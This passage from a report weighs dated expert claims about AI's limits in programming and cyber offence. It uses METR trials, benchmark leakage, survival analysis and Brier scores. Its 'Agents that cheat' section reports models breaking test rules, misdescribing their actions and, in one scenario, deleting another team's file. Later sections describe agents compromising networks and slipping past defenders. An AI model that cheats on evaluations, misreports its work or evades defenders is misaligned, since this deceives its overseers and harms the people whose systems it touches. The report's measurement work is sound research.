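### The end of programmers by 1985

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made a more drastic forecast in a 1960 essay about what companies would look like in 1985. He thought machines would be technically able to do any job in a company well before then. He also thought it much more likely that programming would die out as an occupation, because computers would learn to program themselves, than that programmers would come to dominate companies.

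By 1985 there were many times more programmers than in 1960. Simon was partly right about the technology, since compilers had taken over much of what a programmer of 1960 did by hand. But as programs became cheaper to write, people wanted more and larger programs. Amodei allowed for something like this in 2025, saying that AI would make programmers more productive as long as it still needed them for small parts of the work.

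### Slower with AI

Programmers have also misjudged how much AI was already helping them. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Otherwise, developers would have used AI where it suited the task, and the results would have mixed the effect of the tool with the effect of that choice.

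The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed AI had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning were less accurate than the developers, predicting savings of nearly 40%.

The result applies to people who knew their code thoroughly and used the tools of early 2025, mostly an AI-assisted editor. It doesn't show that AI slowed down beginners or people working on unfamiliar programs.

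METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those METR asked said they were withholding tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

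For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, seven take nine hours each and three take one hour each, so the total is 66 hours instead of 100, a saving of 34%. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a pattern that fits this explanation. The time saving was 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Both figures cover only the tasks developers submitted. The tasks they held back might have shown a larger gain, though the first trial gives reason not to rely on developers' own expectations.

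METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The two can differ because people use AI for things that are quick to make but not very important, such as an attractive display of their data.

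There are good reasons to doubt the size of these claims. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown in its first trial. The trial participants were different people doing different work, but their results had shown how easily developers imagine a gain. METR's own staff, who knew about those results, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see the public output of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

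The newest experiment gave everyone the same task, which avoids the problem of withheld tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a language model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment only compares the two models. The task was also easy to check, since anyone can time a program.

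The 19% slowdown is out of date as an estimate of AI's effect on programmers in late 2026. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but it has no trustworthy figure for how much faster. The first trial is more worth remembering for the gap between developers' estimates of their speed and their measured speed, because most claims about AI's effect on programming still come from people's own estimates.

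### Answers the model has already seen

People can also announce too early that AI has mastered a task, when the model has only seen the answers in its training data. In March 2023 the engineer Horace He tried GPT-4 on easy problems from a programming contest site. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The problems were of similar difficulty, so the most likely explanation was that GPT-4 had memorized answers to the older ones.

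The effect on a score is easy to calculate. If a share *c* of the answers has leaked and the model gets all of those right, and it solves a share *s* of the remaining tasks by its own efforts, its score will be

*c* + (1 − *c*)*s*

With *c* = 40% and *s* = 30%, the score is 58%, nearly double what the model can really do. Testers can check for leaks by comparing the model's scores on tasks from before and after the end of its training data, as He did, or they can keep their tasks secret. Real leaks are usually less clear-cut than in the formula, because a model may half-remember an answer or have read a discussion of the problem without the solution.

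### Code that passes the tests

A change succeeds on SWE-bench if it passes the project's automatic tests. The project's maintainers also want readable code, documentation and new tests, so they may reject a change that works.

In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but METR judged none of it ready to merge. The agent could do a useful part of each task, but a person would still have had to finish it. The test results alone therefore overstated how much of this work AI could do.

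Later models write better code, but a similar problem appears in companies that use them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million records of programming work at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI at different times, so the study compared changes at each adopter with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it. AI agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise in proportion. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of code changes.

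This is much stronger evidence than results from 18 tasks, though it doesn't show that the AI's code was worse line by line. Larger changes also take longer to review, and reviewers may comment more on code whose author cannot explain it. Whatever the cause, a forecast based on how fast AI writes code would have overestimated how much finished software these firms would get.

### Agents that cheat

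An agent may also reach the goal of a test by breaking its rules. In its 2026 cyber tests, AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for this and found that all five did it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Nobody had told the models to cheat. AISI regards the figures as minimums because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models helped little, since they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

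*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how far cheating can inflate a score. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 security tasks for the company Dreadnode and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Removing them leaves a pass rate of 41.5% × (1 − 0.371), or 26.1%. A strict warning reduced the rate of cheating from 33% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated on some of the tasks they passed, and a warning increased cheating in four models.

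The lower figure, 26.1%, is a minimum estimate of the models' ability, because a model that took a forbidden shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. An audit of this kind can show that a success does not count, but finding out whether the model could have succeeded without cheating requires another run.

Agents cheat on ordinary tasks as well as hacking tests. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the average share of runs in which agents cheated across 25 scenarios of this ordinary kind. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*Frontier Hazard Tracker*) to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that needed to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

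Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so the rate can differ widely between models from the same company. AISI likewise found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thought the details of the model's training mattered a good deal. No single correction for cheating therefore works for every published success. A low cheating rate on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks also doesn't guarantee honest results in a cyber range, where the agent's whole job is to get past obstacles.

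### Attacking a network with active defenders

Some claims about AI's limits still have support in December 2026, but the kind of support varies. The claim that AI cannot reliably break into a network while a security team is watching still stands mainly because nobody has published a proper test of it. AISI's test ranges lacked active defenders and the software defenders usually use, and nobody was watching when GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy.

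Real incidents only partly fill the gap. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can get into a live organisation's systems by themselves, but it does not show how often they would succeed or how well they would do against a security team expecting an attack.

The developers' own assessments now also count against this limit. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it stated that the model met its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, which it had been unable to rule out in August. One route to that threshold is exploiting zero-days in well-protected systems, but such systems may not be actively monitored for intruders. Where they are, a new zero-day may give an agent access, but the agent still has to move through the system undetected.

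This limit also differs from most others because the task can become harder. Defenders can use the same models as attackers, whereas a C compiler doesn't become harder to write once AI can write one. An agent that could beat the average security team of 2026 might fail against the same team a year later, or the reverse. The limit has not yet been tested, so it would be wrong to say that it has held.

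### Work with unclear requirements

There is much better evidence that AI still has trouble with work where nobody has written down exactly what a good result is. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of general ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. This is one employer's judgement of its own kind of work, but the models were the best available and the test was only weeks old.

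The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs, using real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, data analysis and web applications. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and count it as a success if a client would accept it as at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. Fable 5 reached 15.8% in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

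AI still failed at more than four-fifths of these projects, but its success rate had risen sixfold. The testers had also improved the agent's tools, so the rise can't be credited to the models alone. Many of the projects involve images, sound or three-dimensional design, and a model may fail at those because it interprets images poorly rather than because the instructions were vague. Neither test separates failures caused by unclear requirements from failures with other causes.

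In April 2026 METR published early evidence from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents completed some coding tasks that take people weeks. The tasks are clearly specified, since the agent has to reproduce what an existing program does and can always find out the right answer. AI's success at such long tasks makes it unlikely that length alone explains its failures at ordinary projects.

METR's investigation of Anthropic found that models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of this evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so the finding might not carry over to more complex work.

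Security work often depends on facts that are not in the code. In a month-long trial in Britain, teams from nine government organisations used AI to search their published code and identified 407 possible weaknesses, for £13,000 in computing, or about £32 each. Some were critical, but others did not matter much because the department already had another safeguard. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* credits the best findings largely to human experts, who divided up the problem and knew the wider context. The agents produced possible weaknesses much faster than people could check them.

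Testers have therefore checked this limit with current models. So far, the models can do some of this work, but not reliably. A sixfold rise in about a year suggests that the limit may not last.

### Looking after a large system for years

No one appears to have tested whether AI can take charge of a large software system for several years. No one could have finished such a test yet, because even a trial that began in February 2026, when Claude agents wrote their C compiler, would have run for only ten months by now.

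Maintaining a payment system differs from building something new. Maintainers have to remember why earlier programmers made odd-looking choices, decide which old features to drop, and repair the system quickly when it breaks. A poor decision may do no visible harm until the third year, when some other change depends on it. A week-long benchmark cannot detect that harm, however difficult its tasks are.

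Developers are working on one part of the problem, the fixed size of an agent's working memory. Until recently, the usual remedy was to summarise earlier work when the space ran out. OpenAI admits that each summary could lose details such as why a repair had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an experimental method that lets the agent keep notes and search its earlier work. This should help with jobs that last days, but nobody has shown that it is enough for a system that changes hands several times over a decade.

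Some evidence suggests that large amounts of AI-written code burden the people who maintain it. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, reports that the share of builds that succeed has fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. A build is the automatic step that assembles a program and usually tests it. The fall may mean that the code is worse, or only that people now submit more unfinished work because doing so takes little effort. Together with the slower reviews that Chen and Stratton found, the fall suggests that maintaining code has not become easier as quickly as writing it has. But this evidence concerns people and AI working together in 2026, and it doesn't show what an agent could do with full control of a system.

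Responsibility is also a legal question, which tests of ability can't settle. If a payment system loses customers' money, a court will look for a person or company to hold liable. Firms may therefore keep a human in charge long after an agent could do the work, so the human's presence would not be evidence that AI can't do it.

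## Counting the claims, and what the count can prove

This report has so far described nineteen dated claims that AI could not, or would not, do something in security or programming. The table shows the status of each on 5 December 2026.

A claim counts as overturned here even if it was only about the models of the day and a later model did the task, although strictly such a claim is just out of date. The months therefore show how long a claim remained a useful guide, but don't measure its author's judgment. They run from the claim to the first reported success at the grade shown, and a plus sign means the claim still stands.

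| Who | When | Claim | Form | Success so far | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | 1986 | No single development will bring a tenfold gain in software work | Until 1996 | None by the date | Held for 120 |
| Walker | August 2016 | Mayhem will finish last at DEF CON | One contest | None | Held |
| Bugcrowd's hackers (78%) | 2020 | Hackers will keep outperforming AI | Until 2030 | No agreed test | – |
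| Bugcrowd's hackers (72%) | 2023 | AI will not replicate hackers' creativity | Never | No agreed test | – |
| Sanfilippo | January 2024 | GPT-4 fails at complex system programming | Present | Routine, in his own work | 24 |
| NCSC | January 2024 | Moving through a network will rely on human experts | Two years | None by the date | Held for 24 |
| Rohlf | April 2024 | Little evidence that models can find or exploit novel flaws | Present | Once | 7 |
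| Glazunov and Brand | June 2024 | AI tools make no real difference to researchers' daily work | Present | Routine | 22 |
| NCSC | May 2025 | Advanced attacks will need skilled people in the loop | To 2027 | Once | 14 |
| Jin and colleagues | May 2025 | Models pose limited immediate risk as exploit writers | Present | Once | 8 |
| Sanfilippo | May 2025 | Unconventional solutions are extremely hard for models | Present | No agreed test | – |
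| *LiveCodeBench Pro* | June 2025 | Models are well behind elite contest programmers | Present | Once | 3 |
| METR | July 2025 | AI slows experienced developers on their own projects | Present | Probable, but nobody has measured it reliably | – |
| Rohlf | August 2025 | Models cannot write exploits for complicated memory flaws in one reply | Present | None | 16+ |
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | AI cannot reliably carry out long attacks | Present | Reliably, without defenders | 10 |
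| Ptacek's colleague | March 2026 | Agents will only vary documented techniques | No date | None confirmed | 9+ |
| NCSC | March 2026 | No public model has completed the 32-step attack | Present | Once | 1–2 |
| AISI | 2026 | Zero Energy will last "a lot longer" | No date | Reliably | Under 8 |
| Green | July 2026 | AI has not shown the intuition needed to break ciphers like AES | Present | None confirmed | 5+ |

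The table leaves out forecasts that AI would succeed, such as Amodei's, because they overestimate AI when they are wrong, so they need a separate count. It also leaves out remarks that don't name a specific task, such as Brooks's about automatic programming.

AI has overturned nine of the 19 claims. Three held until their date, three still stand, and nobody can score the other four. The nine overturned claims make up 60% of the 15 that can be scored, but this is a very poor estimate of how often such claims fail.

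### Why the raw share misleads

People remember an expert who said that AI could not do something shortly before AI did it, but hardly anyone writes about a claim that is still true. As an invented example, suppose people remember 12 claims and AI has overturned nine of them, or 75%. If another 24 claims still stand but nobody recorded them, the true share is nine out of 36, or 25%. Studying only the 12 remembered claims would not show whether the true share was 75% or 25%.

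Some writers also have a reason to collect one kind of error, forecasts that underestimated AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, lists unpredictability among the things that make every risk worse, because "capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect". That is a fair warning, and the table contains several examples of it. But a chapter about risk has no reason to include abilities that arrived on time or late, so it cannot show how often they arrive early.

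Missing records can also hide claims that failed. A criminal whose AI agent broke into a company unaided would have no reason to announce it. Evidence that attackers use AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that these rarely support attributing a trend to AI with confidence. Some claims about real attacks may therefore have failed earlier than the table shows. For claims about crime, it is unclear whether this bias is larger than the one from forgotten claims that still stand. For claims about programming, the forgotten claims are probably the bigger problem, because developers are eager to publish successes.

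Vague claims are hard to score. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on the context. Nobody can score four of the claims in the table, so the share of failures could be anywhere from 9 out of 19 (47%), if all four turned out to be true, to 13 out of 19 (68%), if all four turned out to be false.

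Some vague claims can be made testable. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend looking for the most reasonable version that evidence could refute, without making a disliked argument stronger or a favoured one weaker than its author intended. One could restate the hackers' view about creativity as "no AI system will discover a kind of flaw that nobody has described", which specialists could test. But the 72% never agreed to that wording, and many may have meant something else, so a refutation would count against the restated claim more than against them.

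Even the nine clear failures are not all independent of one another. The same result, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts on Zero Energy, overturned the claims by Bengio and colleagues and by AISI. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, found most of the Firefox flaws that ended Glazunov and Brand's claim, and it completed the 32-step attack in the same month. It would also have ended the NCSC's claim of January 2024 if that claim had run for three more months. A model that is much better than the last one can overturn several claims at once, and counting them separately makes the experts' mistakes look independent.

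In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) measured this kind of overlap in a public record of AI progress, where 52 of 71 numerical results (73%) came from METR's measurements of time horizons. Costa squared each source's share and added the squares, which gave 0.542. One divided by this total is 1.85, so the record is slightly less varied than if two sources had contributed equally. The 52 results share their tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect all of them.

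The same calculation works for the nine successes in the table. If the Zero Energy result counts as one event that overturned two claims, and a separate event overturned each of the other seven, the squared shares add up to 11/81, and the effective number of events is 81/11, or about 7.4. Even that is too high, because several of the successful models came from the same two companies within a few months.

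### Claims that have not yet failed

The raw share also counts a claim from last month the same as one from 1986. Green's claim has stood for five months and the *LiveCodeBench Pro* claim fell after three, but that does not mean Green's has passed a much harder test. Some of the claims that stand today will fall, and nobody knows when.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know that each of these patients lived at least a certain time, but not how long the patient will live in all. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and the methods for dealing with it are called survival analysis. The most common is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each time *t* when something fails, one counts the cases still under observation just before, *n*, and the failures, *d*. The estimated share that survives beyond that time is

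*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

with one factor for every failure time up to *t*. A censored case counts in *n* for as long as someone has observed it and then drops out, without counting as a failure.

For example, the table gives an exact number of months for six security claims made since the start of 2025. Three failed, after 8 months (Jin and colleagues), 10 months (Bengio and colleagues) and 14 months (the NCSC). The other three have stood for 5 months (Green), 9 months (Ptacek's colleague) and 16 months (Rohlf).

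| Months after the claim | Claims under observation | Failures | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 14 | 2 | 1 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |

The first row has only five claims because Green's is not yet eight months old. The claim by Ptacek's colleague drops out at nine months, which leaves three claims at ten months.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 27% of such claims last more than 14 months. Treating the claims that still stand as permanent would give 50%, and ignoring them would give 0%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate lies between the two because it counts each standing claim as lasting at least as long as it has been observed.

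With so few claims, the 27% estimate is extremely uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 69%. Leaving out the two claims without exact months also made the claims look more durable, because both were soon overturned. Counting the NCSC's March 2026 claim as lasting two months and AISI's as lasting seven lowers the estimate to 19%.

The method correctly handles claims that are still under observation, but it also cannot correct for claims that nobody recorded. If six more security claims from the same period had each stood for 16 months unnoticed, including them would bring the number under observation at the three failure times to 11, 9 and 8, and raise the estimate from 27% to 71%.

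The method also assumes that claims dropping out at a given age were as likely to fail later as those that remain. There are two reasons to doubt this here. The claims by Green and by Ptacek's colleague have not been shown to fail, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the methods behind their December findings, so both claims may already have failed. AI was also improving faster in 2026 than in 2025, so newer claims may not last as long as older ones did.

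A list of dates also leaves out what testers know about partial progress. In March 2026, the NCSC claimed that no public model had finished the 32-step attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the best models were already completing more than half of it, and anyone who knew this would have expected the claim to stop being true soon. In a survival table, it would have looked like any other new claim.

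How to count a claim with an end date depends on what the estimate is for. The NCSC's January 2024 claim about moving through networks held for its full two years, so it succeeded as a forecast. If the estimate measures how long AI took to do the task, the figure is 27 months. Either approach is reasonable, provided that every claim in the estimate is counted the same way.

The longest observation among the six claims is 16 months, so the estimate contains no information about what happens after that.

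### Scoring a forecast that states a probability

Most of the claims in the table give no probability, so each is either right or wrong. The NCSC's assessment of May 2025 also contains a forecast with a probability. Its analysts judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, which means a chance of about 25% to 35% on the fixed scale they use. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), which the UK government published six weeks earlier, sets out the scale's seven steps, from "remote chance" (up to about 5%) to "almost certain" (about 95% or more). The steps on either side of "unlikely" are "highly unlikely" (about 10% to 20%) and "realistic possibility" (about 40% to just under 50%).

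The NCSC thought there was roughly a three-in-ten chance of such an attack, so someone who read "unlikely" as "it won't happen" misunderstood the forecast.

The usual way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, which takes the difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* and squares it:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. Across the range covered by "unlikely", scores run from 0.42 to 0.56 if the event happens and from 0.06 to 0.12 if it does not.

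The NCSC's score is still uncertain. If the break-in at Hugging Face was an "advanced" attack, the score is about 0.49. If it wasn't, and no other attack qualifies in time, the score will be about 0.09. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" includes 2027. These ambiguities limit how useful a precise probability can be.

Taken literally, the assessment's unhedged sentence about keeping skilled people in the loop implies a probability of zero for attacks without them, which scores 1 if such an attack happens. The NCSC also gave a probability for nearly the same event, and the unhedged sentence could score twice as badly as that statement. The analysts surely didn't mean to express certainty, but a reader who had only the unhedged sentence could not have known that.

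A score of 0.49 on a single event would not show that the NCSC's probabilities are badly calibrated. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30% to many events, about three in ten will happen, and each of those will score 0.49. The others will each score 0.09, so the average will be about 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21.

Finding a fault in a forecaster's calibration requires many forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30% to each of ten unrelated events, six or more will still happen about one time in twenty. Suppose that events given 30% really happen half the time, which is a serious error. You would need about 45 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the events really happen 40% of the time, you would need about 170. These figures assume that the events are independent. Forecasts about what AI can do often aren't, since one new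 model can settle several of them, so the number needed would be higher.

It would also be unfair to judge the NCSC by its least successful forecast. Most forecasts in the same assessment are worded more strongly, such as that AI will "almost certainly" make intrusions more effective. An October 2025 update to the international report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), gives that phrase a probability of 95–100%. If nine forecasts at 95% come true and a tenth event, forecast at 30%, also happens, the average Brier score is about 0.05, which looks excellent. But few people doubted that AI would make intrusions more effective. A low average may only mean that the questions were easy, so Brier scores are most informative when several forecasters have answered the same questions.

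### What a fair sample of claims would require

The best evidence on expert forecasting comes from studies that collected the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran one for almost 20 years. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes of a political or economic event, according to likelihood. For example, a government might gain, keep or lose strength at the next election. The study gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that they were overconfident and struggled to outperform simple statistical models.

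Nobody could forget the dull predictions in this study or argue later about what they had meant. Tetlock and colleagues describe two excuses that forecasters otherwise use: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. People who predict that AI will succeed can use the second excuse indefinitely unless their prediction has a fixed date.

Forecasters can avoid overconfidence. In a later tournament, from 2011 to 2013, American intelligence agencies chose more than 200 questions, and five research groups competed for the best Brier scores. Tetlock's group won, with the help of training, teamwork and better ways of combining forecasts. Its forecasters showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters. Having the sponsor choose the questions matters for claims about AI too, because forecasters who choose their own can pick the ones they find easy.

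Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 257 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The database came from an exhaustive search of what was available online, so it is a much better sample than a list of famous mistakes. The dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for other people, and more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The database still covers only predictions that somebody published and kept, and it concerns AI in general, not particular tasks in security or programming.

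Armstrong and colleagues also show why forecasters should not grade their own predictions. They split the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 for the year 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. The volunteers made 531 assessments and found the statement true or weakly true in 42% of them, which is respectable for such specific predictions. Kurzweil's own reviews had credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108, and with 127 out of 147, or about nine in ten.

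Survey averages can leave out the strongest claims about limits even when researchers ask for them. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 549 people when machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Only 31% replied, with rates ranging from 10% in one group to 65% among people who had attended conferences on general AI. When asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never". Müller and Bostrom reported these answers but excluded them from the averages, which therefore describe only the people who expected it to happen. Survival analysis would have included the "never" answers by treating them as dates later than any on the form.

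The closest thing to a fair sample of recent AI forecasts is a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, who were either experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have an answer so far. On four questions about AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then, so the two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84.

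The forecasters underestimated AI, and selective memory cannot explain this result because the organisers fixed the questions in advance. The forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology, since they expected far too much of climate technology, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. But the four AI results are related, and three of them are benchmark scores that rose for largely the same reasons. They are good evidence about one period of rapid progress, but much weaker evidence about how people forecast AI in general.

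A larger survey for 2025 had more balanced results. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast of several hundred people was about right on benchmarks. It was too low for Cybench, a set of security tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that many respondents had not extended the existing trend and some had expected companies to withhold high scores. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, at 88% against an actual 81%. By then, people who followed the field were no longer consistently underestimating AI.

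Other records of AI predictions are growing. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts and superforecasters for new forecasts every month, as in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The annual State of AI Report makes predictions for the coming year and later grades each as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. It graded one prediction, that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery, as only a partial hit because experts did not broadly agree on how significant the reported discoveries were. Defining "meaningful" at the start would have avoided the problem.

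Nobody seems to have collected claims about AI's limits in security and programming in this way, but a researcher could do so from existing documents. They could choose sources without looking at how the claims turned out, such as every NCSC assessment and every developer's safety report since 2023, and copy out every statement that AI cannot do something. The list would then include claims that nobody found interesting as well as the famous ones. People who did not know who made each statement or how it turned out could rewrite it as a testable claim, and another group could grade the results.

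Even a perfect record of this kind would mostly contain claims about the next year or two, because those have had time to prove right or wrong. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on short-term, well-defined questions and poorly calibrated on distant, vague ones. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions was almost unrelated to participants' beliefs about the dangers of AI by 2100. If an expert has correctly predicted what the next year's models would be unable to do, that is some reason to trust their prediction for the year after, but little reason to trust their view on whether machines will ever do it.

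## How to set odds on a limit claimed today

Somebody who hears that AI cannot yet do a task usually wants to know how likely that is to change within a period they can plan for, such as the next year. The nineteen claims in the table are too few, and too unevenly collected, to give an exact answer. They do give a rough starting figure, which a forecaster can adjust for the case in hand:

1. Rewrite the claim so that a test could show it to be false.
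2. Find out how long similar claims have lasted, and convert that into a chance of failing within the period.
3. Ask how good the elicitation was, and whether scores were still rising at the largest budget anyone tried.
4. Ask whether a computer can cheaply check the result.
5. Check the trend, including partial successes.
6. Write down a probability and a date for reviewing it.

The lifetimes of similar claims come early in the list because they are easy to overlook after a striking recent result, such as a model taking over a network in five hours.

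A claim is more likely to fail if elicitation was weak, if scores still rise with the budget, if the task is easy to check, or if the number of completed steps keeps climbing while complete successes stay at zero.

The simplest way to make these adjustments is to turn the chance *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiply. Doubling the odds turns 20% into 33% and 50% into 67%. The multipliers are unmeasured judgements, and the reasons behind them overlap, since a model that gains from a larger budget will probably also show a rising trend. Most multipliers should therefore stay between a half and two.

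### From a lifetime to a yearly chance

Suppose half of all claims of some kind fail within *m* months, half of the rest fail in the next *m* months, and so on. After 12 months a share of 2^(−12/*m*) still stands, so the chance that a claim fails within a year is

1 − 2^(−12/*m*)

| Median lifetime *m* | Chance of failing within a year |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 75% |
| 12 months | 50% |
| 24 months | 29% |
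| 36 months | 21% |
| 60 months | 13% |

For a different period, its length in months replaces the 12.

The survival estimate for the six recent security claims falls below one half at 14 months, which gives a 45% chance that a claim fails in a given year. Adding the six imaginary forgotten claims raises the estimated share that last longer than 14 months to 71%. If claims fail at a constant rate, the median is then 28 months and the yearly chance of failure is 26%.

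The formula assumes that the monthly risk never changes, so a claim three years old is as likely to fail next month as one made yesterday. The estimated risk will be too low if AI is improving faster than it did when the earlier claims were proved wrong. If the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic halved the lifetimes of claims, a median of 36 months would become 18, and the yearly chance of failure would rise from 21% to 37%.

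It can also be too high, because the claims that are easiest to disprove tend to fail first. Suppose that half of all new claims have a median lifetime of 6 months and the other half 60 months, and nobody can tell which are which. A new claim then has a 44% chance of failing within a year. After two years, more than nine in ten of the surviving claims belong to the longer-lived group, and a surviving claim has an 18% chance of failing within the next year. An old claim should therefore get lower odds of failing than a new one, unless progress has sped up enough to cancel the difference.

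### A network with a security team

People still say that AI cannot take over a well-defended network undetected. A testable version of this claim is that no AI agent will pass the following test by 5 December 2027. Working from one instruction without human help, the agent must gain administrator control of a company network before the company's security team raises an alarm. It must succeed in at least six of ten attempts, using under $1,000 of computing for each. The security team works round the clock, may use any defensive product then on sale, and does not know when the attempts will come.

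The numbers below are illustrations of the method. The starting figure of 35% lies about halfway between the 26% and the 45%.

| Step | Multiply the odds by | Chance of failing by December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetimes of similar claims | – | 35% |
| Elicitation and budget | 1.5 | 45% |
| Cheap checking | 0.7 | 36% |
| Trend | 2 | 53% |

The first multiplier is above 1 because the claim rests mostly on the absence of a test. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports AISI's view that better tools, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve on the Zero Energy results. The range was easier than the claim requires, so the multiplier is not higher. The range had automated protection but no defenders, and AISI had turned off some Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

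Being able to check results easily helps an attacker less here than in writing exploits, because an agent can confirm at once that it controls a machine but not that nobody has noticed. A developer could train agents against a private copy of the defensive software and count the alarms, but could not as easily simulate how a tired analyst reacts to an odd login at four in the morning.

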